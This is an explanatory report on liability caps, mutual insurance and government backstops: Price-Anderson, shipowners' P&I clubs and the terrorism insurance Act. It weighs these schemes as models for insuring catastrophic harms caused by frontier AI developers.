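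The insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs by 2003, when the last of the litigation ended. That was roughly half of the $140 million available at the time of the accident. No US nuclear accident has led to larger claims, so the owners have never had to pay the shared charge. The system has paid small claims quickly, but it has not been tested with billions of dollars of claims.

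Most of the cost of Three Mile Island fell on its owner. The cleanup took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion, but the owner had only $300 million of property insurance.

### How large is the hidden subsidy?

The cap benefits owners even if no accident ever exceeds it, because they don't have to insure against larger losses. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) used insurance premiums to estimate the value of this benefit in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*.

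In the mid-1980s, insurers charged about $400,000 a year for the first $160 million of cover. Allowing 30% for their costs and profits left $280,000 a year for expected claims. The NRC estimated that a worst-case accident would cause $10 billion in damage and had a probability of 0.8 in a million per reactor each year. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve for the probability of each size of accident to these two estimates, then used it to calculate the average yearly damage above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the $560 million cap, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988.

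Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the policy. The insurers paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident, so a $1 billion accident would cost them $160 million. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only when total damage was less than $160 million. Because the $280,000 had to cover large accidents as well as small ones, it implied that accidents were less likely than the curve suggested. The correction reduced the estimates to $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

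In a doctoral thesis, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst (2006) found that both papers had also left a term out of the formula for the curve. Correcting the formula almost eliminated the estimated subsidy. When Horst then used a different model and raised the worst case to $500 billion, the estimate rose back to several million dollars.

| Estimated subsidy per reactor per year | $560 million cap | Cap after 1988 |
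|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, same model with the formula corrected | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, different model and a $500 billion worst case | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |

A rough check supports Horst's correction. If the worst accident costs $10 billion and the cap is $7 billion, the cap saves the owner at most $3 billion per accident. For the subsidy to reach $2.3 million a year per reactor, each reactor would need to have such an accident at least once every 1,300 years of operation. All these calculations used the NRC's estimate of once every 1.25 million years.

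But Horst's $3,000 depends on the $10 billion worst case, which left out deaths and injuries. The method also assumes that insurers knew the true odds when they set their premiums. Anthony Heyes, who helped make the first correction, rejected that assumption in the magazine Regulation (2002), arguing that insurers don't know the odds either. He called both sets of estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". He guessed that the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor that generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, that is $40 million to $2.4 billion a year. Even the low end is more than ten times his published estimate for the higher cap.

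All these estimates measure expected losses, which are only part of what insurance costs. Suppose the owners together had to arrange cover for a $100 billion accident, and investors wanted 5% a year to keep the $84 billion above today's cap available. That would cost about $4.2 billion a year, or $44 million per reactor, even if everyone agreed the accident was extremely unlikely. This may explain why the industry still says it could not build new reactors without the cap. However, Horst points out that an owner without a cap could still go bankrupt, which would limit its losses, so comparing the cap with unlimited liability exaggerates the subsidy.

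It is even harder to tell whether the cap makes plants less safe. Heyes and Liston-Heyes's *Capping Environmental Liability* argues that once damage exceeds the cap, liability gives the operator no further reason to stop an accident from getting worse. According to Horst, another study by Dubin and Rothwell found no sign that plants near large populations, where an accident would do more harm, were quicker to improve safety. But owners have strong financial reasons besides liability to avoid accidents. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC fined the owner about $6 million, while repairs and replacement electricity reportedly cost it hundreds of millions.

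### The owners' institute and their mutual

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island criticised the industry as well as its regulator. Before the end of 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect plants. Its teams, which include staff from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years, and its ratings are confidential. In 1980 plant owners also began to insure one another through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

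Inspections affect what owners pay for insurance. A plant with a better rating from the institute can get a lower premium from the mutual. American Nuclear Insurers also sends its own engineers to the plants and shares their reports and recommendations with the owners. It considers the plant's size, its accident risk, and the people and property nearby when setting premiums. However, a 20% discount on the average liability premium for a single-reactor site would save the owner only about $220,000 a year. Discounts this small probably matter less than the inspectors' advice or the threat of losing cover.

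That threat is serious because a company that left the institute would lose the insurance it needs to run its reactor. The NRC requires owners to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. Only the mutual sells this insurance, and it requires its members to belong to the institute.

Trout cites two studies that found the institute very effective. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1996 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes a power company whose managers had ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The other, a 2022 study by J. E. Gudgel, also describes how the insurers' specialised engineers regularly inspect plants.

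The book's title refers to the risk that a serious accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. This gave each company a reason to put pressure on careless operators. Neither study could compare reactors inside and outside the institute, because every US operator joined. Federal rules also became stricter after 1979. The evidence that the institute improved safety is therefore weaker than the evidence from Michigan's fuel tanks.

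The nuclear mutual is a limited model for AI developers because it covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages, not harm to other people. Claims from the public go to American Nuclear Insurers and then to all the owners through the shared charge. The mutual can also estimate its largest loss much more easily than an insurer could estimate the harm from an AI accident, because an owner knows roughly what its plant is worth.

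A strict federal regulator, the NRC, also backed the mutual and the institute. It licenses every reactor, keeps its own inspectors at the plants, and can order unsafe reactors to shut down. In a later paper that Trout cites, Rees and a co-author list the constant threat of government action among the conditions that made self-regulation work. That threat may now be weakening. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the NRC has proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules after an executive order told it to encourage new nuclear power.

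### Trout's case for copying the regime

Trout's 2024 paper proposes similar rules for Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or what was harmed (such as a power grid). The model's developer would be strictly and exclusively liable up to a cap and would have to buy insurance.

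Trout expects insurers to form a single pool, as they did for nuclear power, because no insurer could bear such large risks alone. The pool could press for stricter regulation and give frank safety advice without losing customers to a rival. It would have to study how a model could cause a disaster, because there would be too few past disasters to calculate the risk from. Governments would deal with the losses that even the pool could not insure.

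Trout proposes a much higher cap than Price-Anderson's, well above what a developer could pay by itself, but suggests that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would lead companies to do less without making them more careful. Price-Anderson's $16.3 billion cap would be lower than the hypothetical developer's $20 billion in assets. Under that cap, the $150 million safety measure would save an uninsured developer about $82 million a year instead of $100 million, giving the developer even less reason to adopt it.

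A cap of $200 billion would avoid that problem, but insurers would not cover anything close to it. Trout's 2025 proposal set the minimum compulsory cover at about $2 billion.

### Where AI differs from nuclear power

The owners of the 95 covered reactors can share a very large loss. Five frontier AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the reactor owners' combined $15 billion, and an accident that made customers afraid of AI could leave all five short of money at the same time.

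Insurers can also study reactors more easily than AI models. A reactor runs for decades with few changes to its basic design, and engineers can estimate how often its pumps and valves fail and which combinations of failures would melt the core. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, and nobody has a comparable way to calculate the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon.

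Exclusive liability works for reactors partly because investigators can trace a radioactive leak to one plant. An attacker might use several companies' AI models, or a model that anyone can download, so a court might not be able to tell which developer should pay.

Power companies had less reason than AI developers do to hide safety information from one another. In 1979 most power companies were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another company run its reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and safety research can reveal how a company builds its models. A mutual of AI developers would have to overcome its members' incentive to hide safety information.

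Lawmakers would also need to decide which developers to include. Reactors with a capacity of less than 100 megawatts are exempt from the owners' shared charge. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which could generate 462 megawatts together, but the plant would need no more than $74 million of private cover, and its total liability would be capped at $560 million, the same figure as in 1957. A rule that applied only to AI models above a certain size could leave a similar gap, because smaller models keep becoming more capable.

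The United States also has no agency that licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. AI developers could found an institute to inspect one another, but if a company ignored its warnings, the institute would have no regulator to report to that could shut down the company's models.

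## Could AI developers insure one another?

Frontier AI developers could form a mutual to share the cost of harm they cause to other people. Shipowners have shared this kind of risk since the 1850s, and large American companies did so when liability insurance ran short in the 1980s. The nuclear plant owners' mutual is a weaker precedent because it pays for damage to its members' own plants. Sharing losses would make each developer less careful unless the members also set and enforced safety rules.

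### Why members may supervise one another well

The customers of a mutual insurer own it, so they share any money left over and pay more when claims are high. Each member therefore has a reason to care how careful the others are. A mutual also has no outside investors who gain when it pays its customers less. Because members know the work, they are better able to tell useful precautions from those that only add paperwork, and they can expel a member that refuses to improve.

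American textile mills are an early example of companies insuring one another. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, had made his mill safer against fire, but in 1835 his insurer would not lower the premium. Allen and other owners formed a mutual insurer that accepted only well-protected mills and inspected them.

Trout takes several of these arguments from Henry Hansmann, a law professor who compared the two kinds of insurer in 1985. Smith and Stutzer (1995) argue in *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard* that mutuals arose to deal with moral hazard and with uncertainty about the group's total losses. Suppose an industry's claims next year could cost either $100 million or $300 million. An investor-owned insurer has to charge enough to cover $300 million or raise capital for it. A mutual can collect $200 million, then refund $100 million if claims are low or ask members for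 another $100 million if they are high.

Developers that insure one another may not need to know how likely a loss is. *A theoretical note on the mutual insurance cooperatives* describes the economist Göran Skogh's theory of sharing unpredictable losses. Four developers could disagree about whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 1% and still agree to each pay a quarter of the cost of any accident, as long as they thought their risks were about equal. An outside insurer has to estimate that chance before it can quote a premium.

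The benefits of mutual insurance depend on members being able to see what the others do. *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991) models people who help one another with losses on top of ordinary insurance. Such help is beneficial if they can observe each other's effort perfectly, but harmful if they know no more than the insurer does.

Trout reports that scholars agree mutuals are better at preventing losses, and that nearly all the best-known successes involve them, including insurers of law firms and police forces. This is limited evidence for mutual ownership, because mutuals tend to form in trades whose members already resemble and trust one another. American Nuclear Insurers, which the plant owners do not own, also inspects plants and adjusts premiums for safety, so an insurer's focus on one industry may matter as much as who owns it.

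### Shipowners' clubs

British shipowners formed small mutual associations in the eighteenth century, when their only alternatives were individual underwriters and two chartered corporations with monopoly privileges, according to Pearson and Doe's *Organizational Choice in UK Marine Insurance*. From the 1850s they also founded mutuals for liabilities that ordinary ship policies excluded, such as part of the damage from collisions. These mutuals are now the protection and indemnity clubs, which cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025).

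The clubs divide large claims among themselves and then pass the largest to reinsurers. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27* gives the current layers.

| Part of one claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| Next $90 million | All the clubs, through a pool |
| Next $2.25 billion | Mostly reinsurers |
| Next $1 billion | A further reinsurance policy that the clubs buy together |

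A $500 million claim would therefore cost the shipowner's club $10 million plus its share of the next $90 million, and the remaining $400 million would pass to the reinsurance layer. According to the UK P&I Club, the clubs' shared captive insurer, Hydra, keeps some of the risk, which makes prices steadier. Each club's share of the pool depends partly on its own claims record, so a club that admits careless owners pays more.

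Shipowners in a protection and indemnity (P&I) club pay premiums at the start of the year. If claims are higher than expected, the club asks for more money, and it sometimes gives refunds after a good year, according to Interlegal's *A P&I Primer*. Because each owner is both customer and insurer, the arrangement requires more information sharing than ordinary insurance. *Mutuality in P&I Insurance* (2009), a thesis, finds that being mutual gives clubs no particular advantage in deciding whom to admit, although they do spread information informally.

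Clubs also send surveyors to inspect ships, and they can refuse to renew an owner's cover. Refusal is a severe threat because nearly all major oil terminals turn away ships without this insurance. According to CSIS, the United States and its European allies used this requirement in 2012, when sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil and Iran's exports plummeted. An AI developer expelled from a club today would face no comparable barrier and could go on selling its models.

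In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* hit and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. Reinsurance then became more expensive for every category of ship, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*, which also mentions an active hurricane season. For 2026/27 the charge fell for most categories but not for container ships. So owners everywhere helped pay for one accident, though the charge still varied by type of ship. It is hard to tell how much safer the clubs have made shipping, because few large ships sail outside them for comparison.

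The layers total $3.35 billion, about a fifteenth of the hypothetical developer's $50 billion accident. The clubs took more than a century to reach that figure, and they could spread the cost across tens of thousands of ships.

### ACE and XL

Thirty-four large companies founded ACE in 1985, and 68 founded XL the following year, with help from the broker Marsh & McLennan and the bank J.P. Morgan. Both insurers covered the part of very large liability claims above an amount that the buyer paid itself or insured elsewhere. The founders supplied the capital and bought the policies, so in practice they were insuring one another.

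The founders were better placed to insure one another than AI developers are. Chemical companies, banks and manufacturers seldom suffer a large loss for the same reason in the same year, so the founders' money could back many unrelated risks.

ACE and XL did not stay under their customers' control. As the shortage ended, they took on other business and sold shares to the public, XL in 1991 and ACE in 1993. AXA bought XL in 2018. ACE bought Chubb in 2016, took its name, and is now among the insurers that have filed for AI exclusions. ACE and XL did give large companies cover they could not get elsewhere, but the founders seem to have wanted cover more than supervision. A mutual owned by AI developers with the same priorities would do little for safety.

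### Four developers that share their losses

Suppose four developers each have $20 billion in assets and a 1% annual chance of an accident that costs others $50 billion. They agree to split any member's loss equally. If one has an accident, each pays $12.5 billion, so the victims receive the full $50 billion instead of $20 billion and no developer goes bankrupt.

The agreement weakens each member's own reason to be careful. The $150 million safety measure halves the chance of an accident, which saves the member that adopts it 0.5% of $12.5 billion, or $62.5 million a year. Without the agreement, that member would have saved $100 million. But the measure also saves each of the other three members $62.5 million, so the group saves $250 million.

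If all four adopt the measure, each spends $150 million a year and saves $250 million, a net gain of $100 million. But any one of them could save $87.5 million a year by quietly skipping the measure while the others kept to it. The group therefore gains by making the measure a condition of membership, and has to check that members comply.

The gain also depends on how much of the loss the members share.

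| Arrangement | The developer at fault pays | Each other member pays | Its own yearly saving from the measure | The group's yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mutual | $20 billion | Nothing | $100 million | $100 million |
| Members share the first $2 billion | $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $100 million | $107.5 million |
| Members share the whole loss equally | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $62.5 million | $250 million |
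| The developer at fault pays all it has, and the others share the rest | $20 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $250 million |

A developer would not choose to adopt the measure under any arrangement. A mutual that covered only the first $2 billion would not require it either, because the members together would save less than the measure costs. They would gain from requiring it only if the shared limit were above about $13 billion. A small mutual might still require cheaper precautions.

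The last arrangement combines the best incentives with full compensation, but it bankrupts the developer at fault, so no developer would volunteer for it. A law could impose something similar. Trout and colleagues discuss having the rest of the industry cover what a bankrupt developer cannot pay, which would also encourage developers to police one another.

Even the equal-sharing mutual is expensive to join. With the measure in place, each member expects to spend $400 million a year, $150 million on safety and $250 million on losses. A developer that stays out and takes no extra care expects to lose only $200 million a year, because the victims bear the rest. A cautious board might still join, because each year the company would face about a 2% chance of losing $12.5 billion instead of a 1% chance of losing everything.

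Two accidents in one year would cost $100 billion, but the four developers together have only $80 billion. All four would go bankrupt, and $20 billion of harm would go uncompensated. Without the mutual, two developers would survive, but the victims would receive only $40 billion. If accidents are independent, a year with two or more comes about once in 1,700 years. If each accident instead had a one-in-ten chance of being accompanied by one at another member that year, such a year would come about once in 250 years. Even a single accident would leave the members with $30 billion together, too little to pay for another until they had rebuilt their assets.

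### Would the leading developers join?

Real developers differ greatly in size. A member with only $10 billion could not pay its $12.5 billion share, and the others would have to make up the difference. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would make it the member most likely to cover the others' shortfalls.

A developer that rich has enough at stake to adopt the safety measure on its own, and then expects to lose $250 million a year from its own accidents. If it joined a mutual with three developers that had not adopted the measure, its expected losses would rise to about $437 million. If all four had adopted it, its expected losses would stay at $250 million but come as smaller, more frequent losses. The leader therefore has good reason to stay out unless the mutual's rules are strict and its members enforce them.

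*The Formation of Mutual Insurers in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Ligon and Thistle, 2005) finds that people with low risks may prefer a small mutual of their own. The most careful developers might do the same and shut out the careless ones, leaving their accidents uninsured. The leading developer may not be the safest member either, because the company with the most capable model may be most able to cause a catastrophe. The others might not want to share its losses.

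Some people at the leading companies are at least considering the idea. Trout and colleagues, who recommend a mutual, include an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, though neither speaks for their employer.

AI developers could suffer losses at the same time because they build their models in similar ways and buy chips and computing from many of the same suppliers. A technique that gets round one model's safeguards often works on others, so a single discovery could lead to accidents at several members of a mutual. Court decisions would also affect all members. If a court ruled that training on copyrighted books was illegal, each might owe damages, and sharing the bill equally would help nobody, so a mutual would do better to exclude such claims.

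Trout and colleagues expect ordinary insurers to help run the mutual but not to supply most of the money. The mutual could also sell catastrophe bonds, but these are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. Such bonds make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

**Secrecy.** A mutual has to investigate accidents, and Trout and colleagues note that a thorough investigation may need access to the model itself, which raises concerns about trade secrets and security. If members refuse that access, they share losses without seeing each other's efforts to prevent accidents, the problem that *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* warns about. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies lend staff for inspections. Members would probably accept this only if the engineers could not take what they learned back to their employers. As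 a partial precedent, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but these models were already on the market, and neither company had to act on the other's findings.

**Competition law.** If developers' customers required proof of insurance and only the mutual sold it, refusing to cover a new model would block a competitor's product and could look like a boycott, even if the decision was sincerely about safety. US law exempts much of the insurance business from federal competition rules where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. That exception was central to the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in the states' case against insurers. An agreement among rivals to delay their models for extra testing would also be legally risky, because in 1978 the Court rejected public safety as a defense of engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

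The shipowners' clubs have faced similar suspicion. They agree to limit how far they undercut one another to win members, and *Collude or Compete* (Min, 2010) calls them a "marine mutual insurance cartel". The European Commission opened an investigation in 2010 and closed it in 2012 without finding a breach. Developers could reduce the antitrust risk by having independent staff make decisions using published criteria, but a clear statutory exemption would be safer.

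Deployers may form mutuals sooner than developers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers mutuals plausible in sectors whose members face similar AI risks. Members would share routine losses and buy reinsurance for larger ones. A mutual could take the form of a risk retention group, a liability insurer owned by its members. Congress extended this option to most businesses in 1986, during the liability crisis, and a group licensed in one state can insure members in every state. Hospitals could form one to cover mistakes by their diagnostic models, provided they did not all use the same model.

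### Trout's mandate

Trout doubts that the developers would form a mutual without pressure. Trout's proposal to require the few leading companies to carry $2 billion of catastrophe cover would create that pressure. The policies could not exclude harms that insurers usually avoid covering, such as attacks with biological or chemical weapons and widespread failures of AI agents. The law would also bar pure captives, so no developer could comply by insuring itself.

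Trout contrasts this with a law that would require many developers and deployers to each buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Several insurers would probably sell that cover. They would compete for customers, wait for claims to come in before working out the right price, and exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. Nobody would have much reason to study the worst accidents. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few customers could not risk waiting for claims.

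Private insurers are unlikely to offer $2 billion in coverage, so the developers would have to choose between a mutual, whose surplus they would keep, and the joint underwriting association that Trout wants governments to threaten. The association would probably charge more and do less to prevent accidents. If premiums came to 6% to 10% of the limit, as Trout expects for smaller policies, each developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. That is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would be a heavy burden for a smaller developer. Trout suggests that a law covering smaller companies could scale the required limit to how much business they do.

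Either way, one insurer would probably end up with all the customers. Trout sees this as an advantage, and studies of sole insurers, such as one of housing insurance in Switzerland, find that these insurers invest more in preventing losses. But a sole insurer could also overcharge, so Trout has suggested regulating premiums or encouraging a mutual.

A mutual poses another problem if developers are liable only for negligence. Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a mutual that covered the whole frontier industry could limit its claims by keeping everyone's standards equally modest. Research that raised the standard would make the mutual's members easier to sue. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the mutual saves money only if there are fewer or smaller accidents, although it could still be tempted to save on legal costs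 and settlements.

Trout answers three objections to the plan, including Schwarcz and Wolff's doubt that insurers can judge how risky each AI company is. Trout accepts that this will be hard, but replies that a government agency would have the same trouble, and that an insurer can require particular precautions without putting a price on them. This reply is convincing for precautions that experts already agree on, but they don't yet agree on which precautions would work for the worst accidents.

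An insurer might also lobby for weaker liability, since that would reduce its claims. Trout points out that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of the tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. A mutual of AI developers might behave differently, because its owners would be the defendants. They would have the money and the motive to lobby for lower liability, and the mutual would give them an organisation for doing it.

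The remaining objection is that if private supervision works well, governments may never develop their own expertise in AI. Trout thinks private supervision and government expertise can support each other, and cites insurers that promoted airbags and then lobbied for laws requiring them. But the nuclear owners' institute keeps its ratings confidential, and an AI mutual would have similar reasons not to disclose its members' weaknesses. Lawmakers who wanted to learn from the mutual would have to decide in advance which findings it must report, and to whom.

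## What did the state backstop for terrorism insurance do?

A mutual of AI developers could not pay for several of the largest accidents, so plans for covering such losses usually turn to the government. A state backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private parties cover. The United States created one for nuclear reactors in 1957 and another for terrorism in 2002, after insurers had largely stopped covering attacks. Terrorism cover is now cheap and common, but insurers still say they could not offer enough of it without the government. The government has not yet had to pay a claim for an attack.

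### How terrorism cover disappeared

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers normally covered terrorism in general commercial policies without charging for it (Webel, *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, 2022). The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026).

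Reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Insurers did not want to bear such losses alone, so they asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism too. The Insurance Services Office wrote standard exclusions, as it later did for generative AI, and most states allowed terrorism exclusions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Senators McCormick, Smith, Tillis and Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*. Workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, was an exception because state law does not let insurers exclude terrorism from it or limit what they pay.

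Some customers could still buy cover, but at a much higher price. The economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell reported that O'Hare airport in Chicago had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. The new price was about 275 times as high per dollar of cover. It came to 4.6% of the limit, not far below the 6% to 10% that Trout expects insurers to charge AI developers.

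Airlines had an even more urgent problem. Insurers gave them seven days' notice that they were cancelling most cover for harm to people on the ground from hijacked or attacked aircraft. Airlines could not fly without that cover, so governments, including the US government, took over the risk within days.

### How much building stopped before the Act?

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, about 14 months after the attacks. Trout and colleagues write that the collapse of terrorism insurance "froze construction" in the meantime. This is plausible because banks want the buildings they finance insured against anything that could destroy them, and Insurance Journal reports that projects went on hold because lenders required terrorism cover.

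The evidence suggests a much smaller effect than a freeze. In a 2002 survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, which represents property companies and was lobbying for the Act, members reported that the shortage had delayed or cancelled $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states, about 6% of a year's private construction of offices, shops, factories and similar buildings. The rating agency Moody's also downgraded about $4.5 billion of bonds backed by mortgages on large commercial properties, because an attack could have destroyed buildings without terrorism cover.

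Commercial construction was already falling because of the recession that began in March 2001. In *Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (2005), the Congressional Budget Office found that the Act had little measurable effect on construction or employment. The shortage probably seriously harmed some large or famous buildings and their lenders, but the industry as a whole kept building.

Developers put up many large buildings in the 14 months before the Act existed, which makes some later claims for it hard to accept. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies said that the Act had enabled "virtually every large-scale development anywhere in the country", according to *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034* (Hemenway, 2026).

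### How the Act shares a loss

After an attack, the Treasury Secretary first decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism, in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, and must generally cause damage in the United States. Someone must have committed it to coerce the public or influence the government. The Secretary cannot certify an act that causes less than $5 million in insurance losses. Acts in a war declared by Congress do not qualify, except for workers' compensation.

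In most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, insurers must also offer every customer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. The law does not set the price, and customers can refuse the offer. If they do, the insurer can exclude terrorism or negotiate a narrower form of cover.

The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in total in a calendar year, a threshold called the trigger. Each insurer also has a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the previous year from the kinds of insurance the Act covers. The government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

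Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of relevant premiums has a certified loss of $6 billion. The insurer pays a $1 billion deductible, and the government pays 80% of the remaining $5 billion, or $4 billion. The insurer pays the other $1 billion, for a total of $2 billion. Without the Act, it would have paid the full $6 billion, which is more than a year's premiums.

The trigger matters most to small insurers. An insurer with $100 million of relevant premiums has a deductible of $20 million. But if it loses $150 million in an attack that affects no other insurer, the industry's total loss is below the trigger and the insurer must pay the full $150 million.

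The Act also has an annual cap. Once insurers and the government have paid a combined $100 billion, the government pays no more, and neither does any insurer that has met its deductible. Policyholders would bear the rest of their losses.

Finally, the government gets some or all of its money back after the event through a process called recoupment. The Treasury calculates how much insurers should bear as a group, which is the whole loss up to $58.7 billion in 2026. If they paid less than that, the Treasury must recover 140% of the difference through surcharges on all policies of the relevant kinds, including those of customers who refused terrorism cover.

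In the example, if no other insurer had losses, insurers would have paid only $2 billion of the $6 billion they were supposed to bear. The Treasury would therefore have to collect 140% of the $4 billion difference, or $5.6 billion. Policyholders paid about $327 billion in relevant premiums in 2025, so a surcharge to raise the $5.6 billion would be about 1.7% of one year's premiums.

### Who pays for small and large attacks

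The government's share depends on how large the attack is and how many insurers it affects. The table assumes that the affected insurers have combined premiums of $100 billion, so their deductibles total $20 billion.

| Insured loss | Insurers pay | Government pays at first | Compulsory surcharges on policyholders | Government's final position | Loss left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing | No change | Nothing |
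| $50 billion | $26 billion | $24 billion | $33.6 billion | Gains $9.6 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $31.8 billion | Loses $32.2 billion | Nothing |
| $150 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $31.8 billion | Loses $32.2 billion | $50 billion |

After a $50 billion attack, close to the cost of September 11, the government would mostly provide cash quickly and then make a profit before interest. Businesses that buy insurance would eventually bear the largest share of the loss, though most would have had no connection to the attack. Taxpayers would bear a large loss only from bigger attacks. After those, the Treasury may add further surcharges, but they cannot raise annual premiums by more than 3%.

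Taxpayers used to be more exposed to terrorism losses. Under the rules in force in 2014, a $50 billion attack affecting the ten largest insurers would have left the government with $23 billion of losses after compulsory recoupment, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, GAO testimony by Naamane (2025). That exposure has fallen mainly because the amount insurers must bear as a group has since risen from $27.5 billion to $58.7 billion.

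The Act may save the government money after a moderate attack. In a 2014 study for the research organisation RAND, LaTourrette and Clancy estimated that for losses of up to about $50 billion, federal spending would be higher without the Act. Fewer businesses would have insurance, so Congress would probably spend more on disaster aid, which nobody has to repay. The estimate depends on how generous Congress would be. Within two weeks of the September 11 attacks, Congress approved $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees for airlines, which supports the assumption that it would spend more on aid.

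### Cover returned, and became cheap

Terrorism insurance is now easy to find. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) reports that up to nearly 80% of customers have terrorism cover, depending on the measure. In surveys by the insurance broker Marsh, the share of its large clients with cover rose from 27% in 2003 to 58% in 2005 and then stayed around 60%.

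Smaller businesses often buy a package policy that combines several kinds of insurance, and about 78% of these packages, measured by premium, include terrorism cover. Among large companies with complex property, the broker Aon reports 60% to 70%. Many small-business owners may simply accept the cover because it adds so little to the price of a package policy, so the higher share does not necessarily mean that they worry more about attacks.

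In 2025 terrorism cover made up about 2.6% of the premium on policies that charged for it, and about 31% of insurers added no charge. The price varies by state, averaging less than 1.5% of the premium in some and 3% or more in others. When the Act began, the Insurance Services Office put New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco in its most expensive group. Marsh's surveys have usually found that companies in the Northeast are the most likely to buy the cover and those in the West the least likely.

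Aon, which earns money from arranging terrorism insurance, credits the Act with an 80% fall in the price of terrorism cover for property. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the United States has not had another attack on the scale of September 11 and reinsurers have much more capital than they did in 2002.

Cover is much scarcer for the worst attacks. Insurers only have to offer terrorism cover on the same terms as their other cover, so a property policy that excludes nuclear, biological and chemical damage whatever its cause can also exclude it after an attack. A dirty bomb in a business district could leave property owners with little insurance, although employees would still have workers' compensation.

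### What investors thought of the Act

*An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins, Lewis and Wei, 2004) examined how share prices reacted to 13 events on the way to the Act. It covered banks, builders, insurers, property investment companies, transport companies and utilities, and found mostly negative reactions. If the Act had rescued the industries that lobbied for it, their share prices should have risen as it became more likely to pass.

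For property and liability insurers, the effect was neutral at best. They gained free reinsurance but lost the right to refuse to cover terrorism. The researchers suggest that the other industries may have lost value because the Act hindered better private solutions, or because it left out nuclear, chemical and biological attacks. The Act may also have made investors expect less free aid after the next attack. Trout calls it charity hazard when an expected government rescue limits what a company has to lose. Such a company may see little benefit in a law that encourages it to buy insurance instead.

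Share prices moved for many other reasons in 2002, and investors may have misjudged the Act. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the shortage of insurance was crippling these industries, and it agrees with the Congressional Budget Office's finding on construction.

### Did owners spend less on protection?

There is little direct evidence on whether the backstop made businesses less careful about security. The Congressional Budget Office warned that subsidised cover creates moral hazard. But terrorism cover is so cheap that a discount for better security would hardly matter. A business that pays $200,000 a year for property insurance would pay about $5,200 of that for terrorism cover. Halving that charge would save $2,600 a year, which would not pay for a month of a security guard's time.

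Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2005) argue in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* that less protection is not always bad. If one tower installs barriers and guards, an attacker may choose the tower next door. The first owner is safer, but the city may be no safer. Each owner therefore has a reason to spend too much on security that only moves the danger, and a government subsidy for insurance can reduce this waste. But a subsidy may also discourage precautions such as better fire escapes, which save lives without sending the attacker elsewhere.

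### Britain charges for its guarantee

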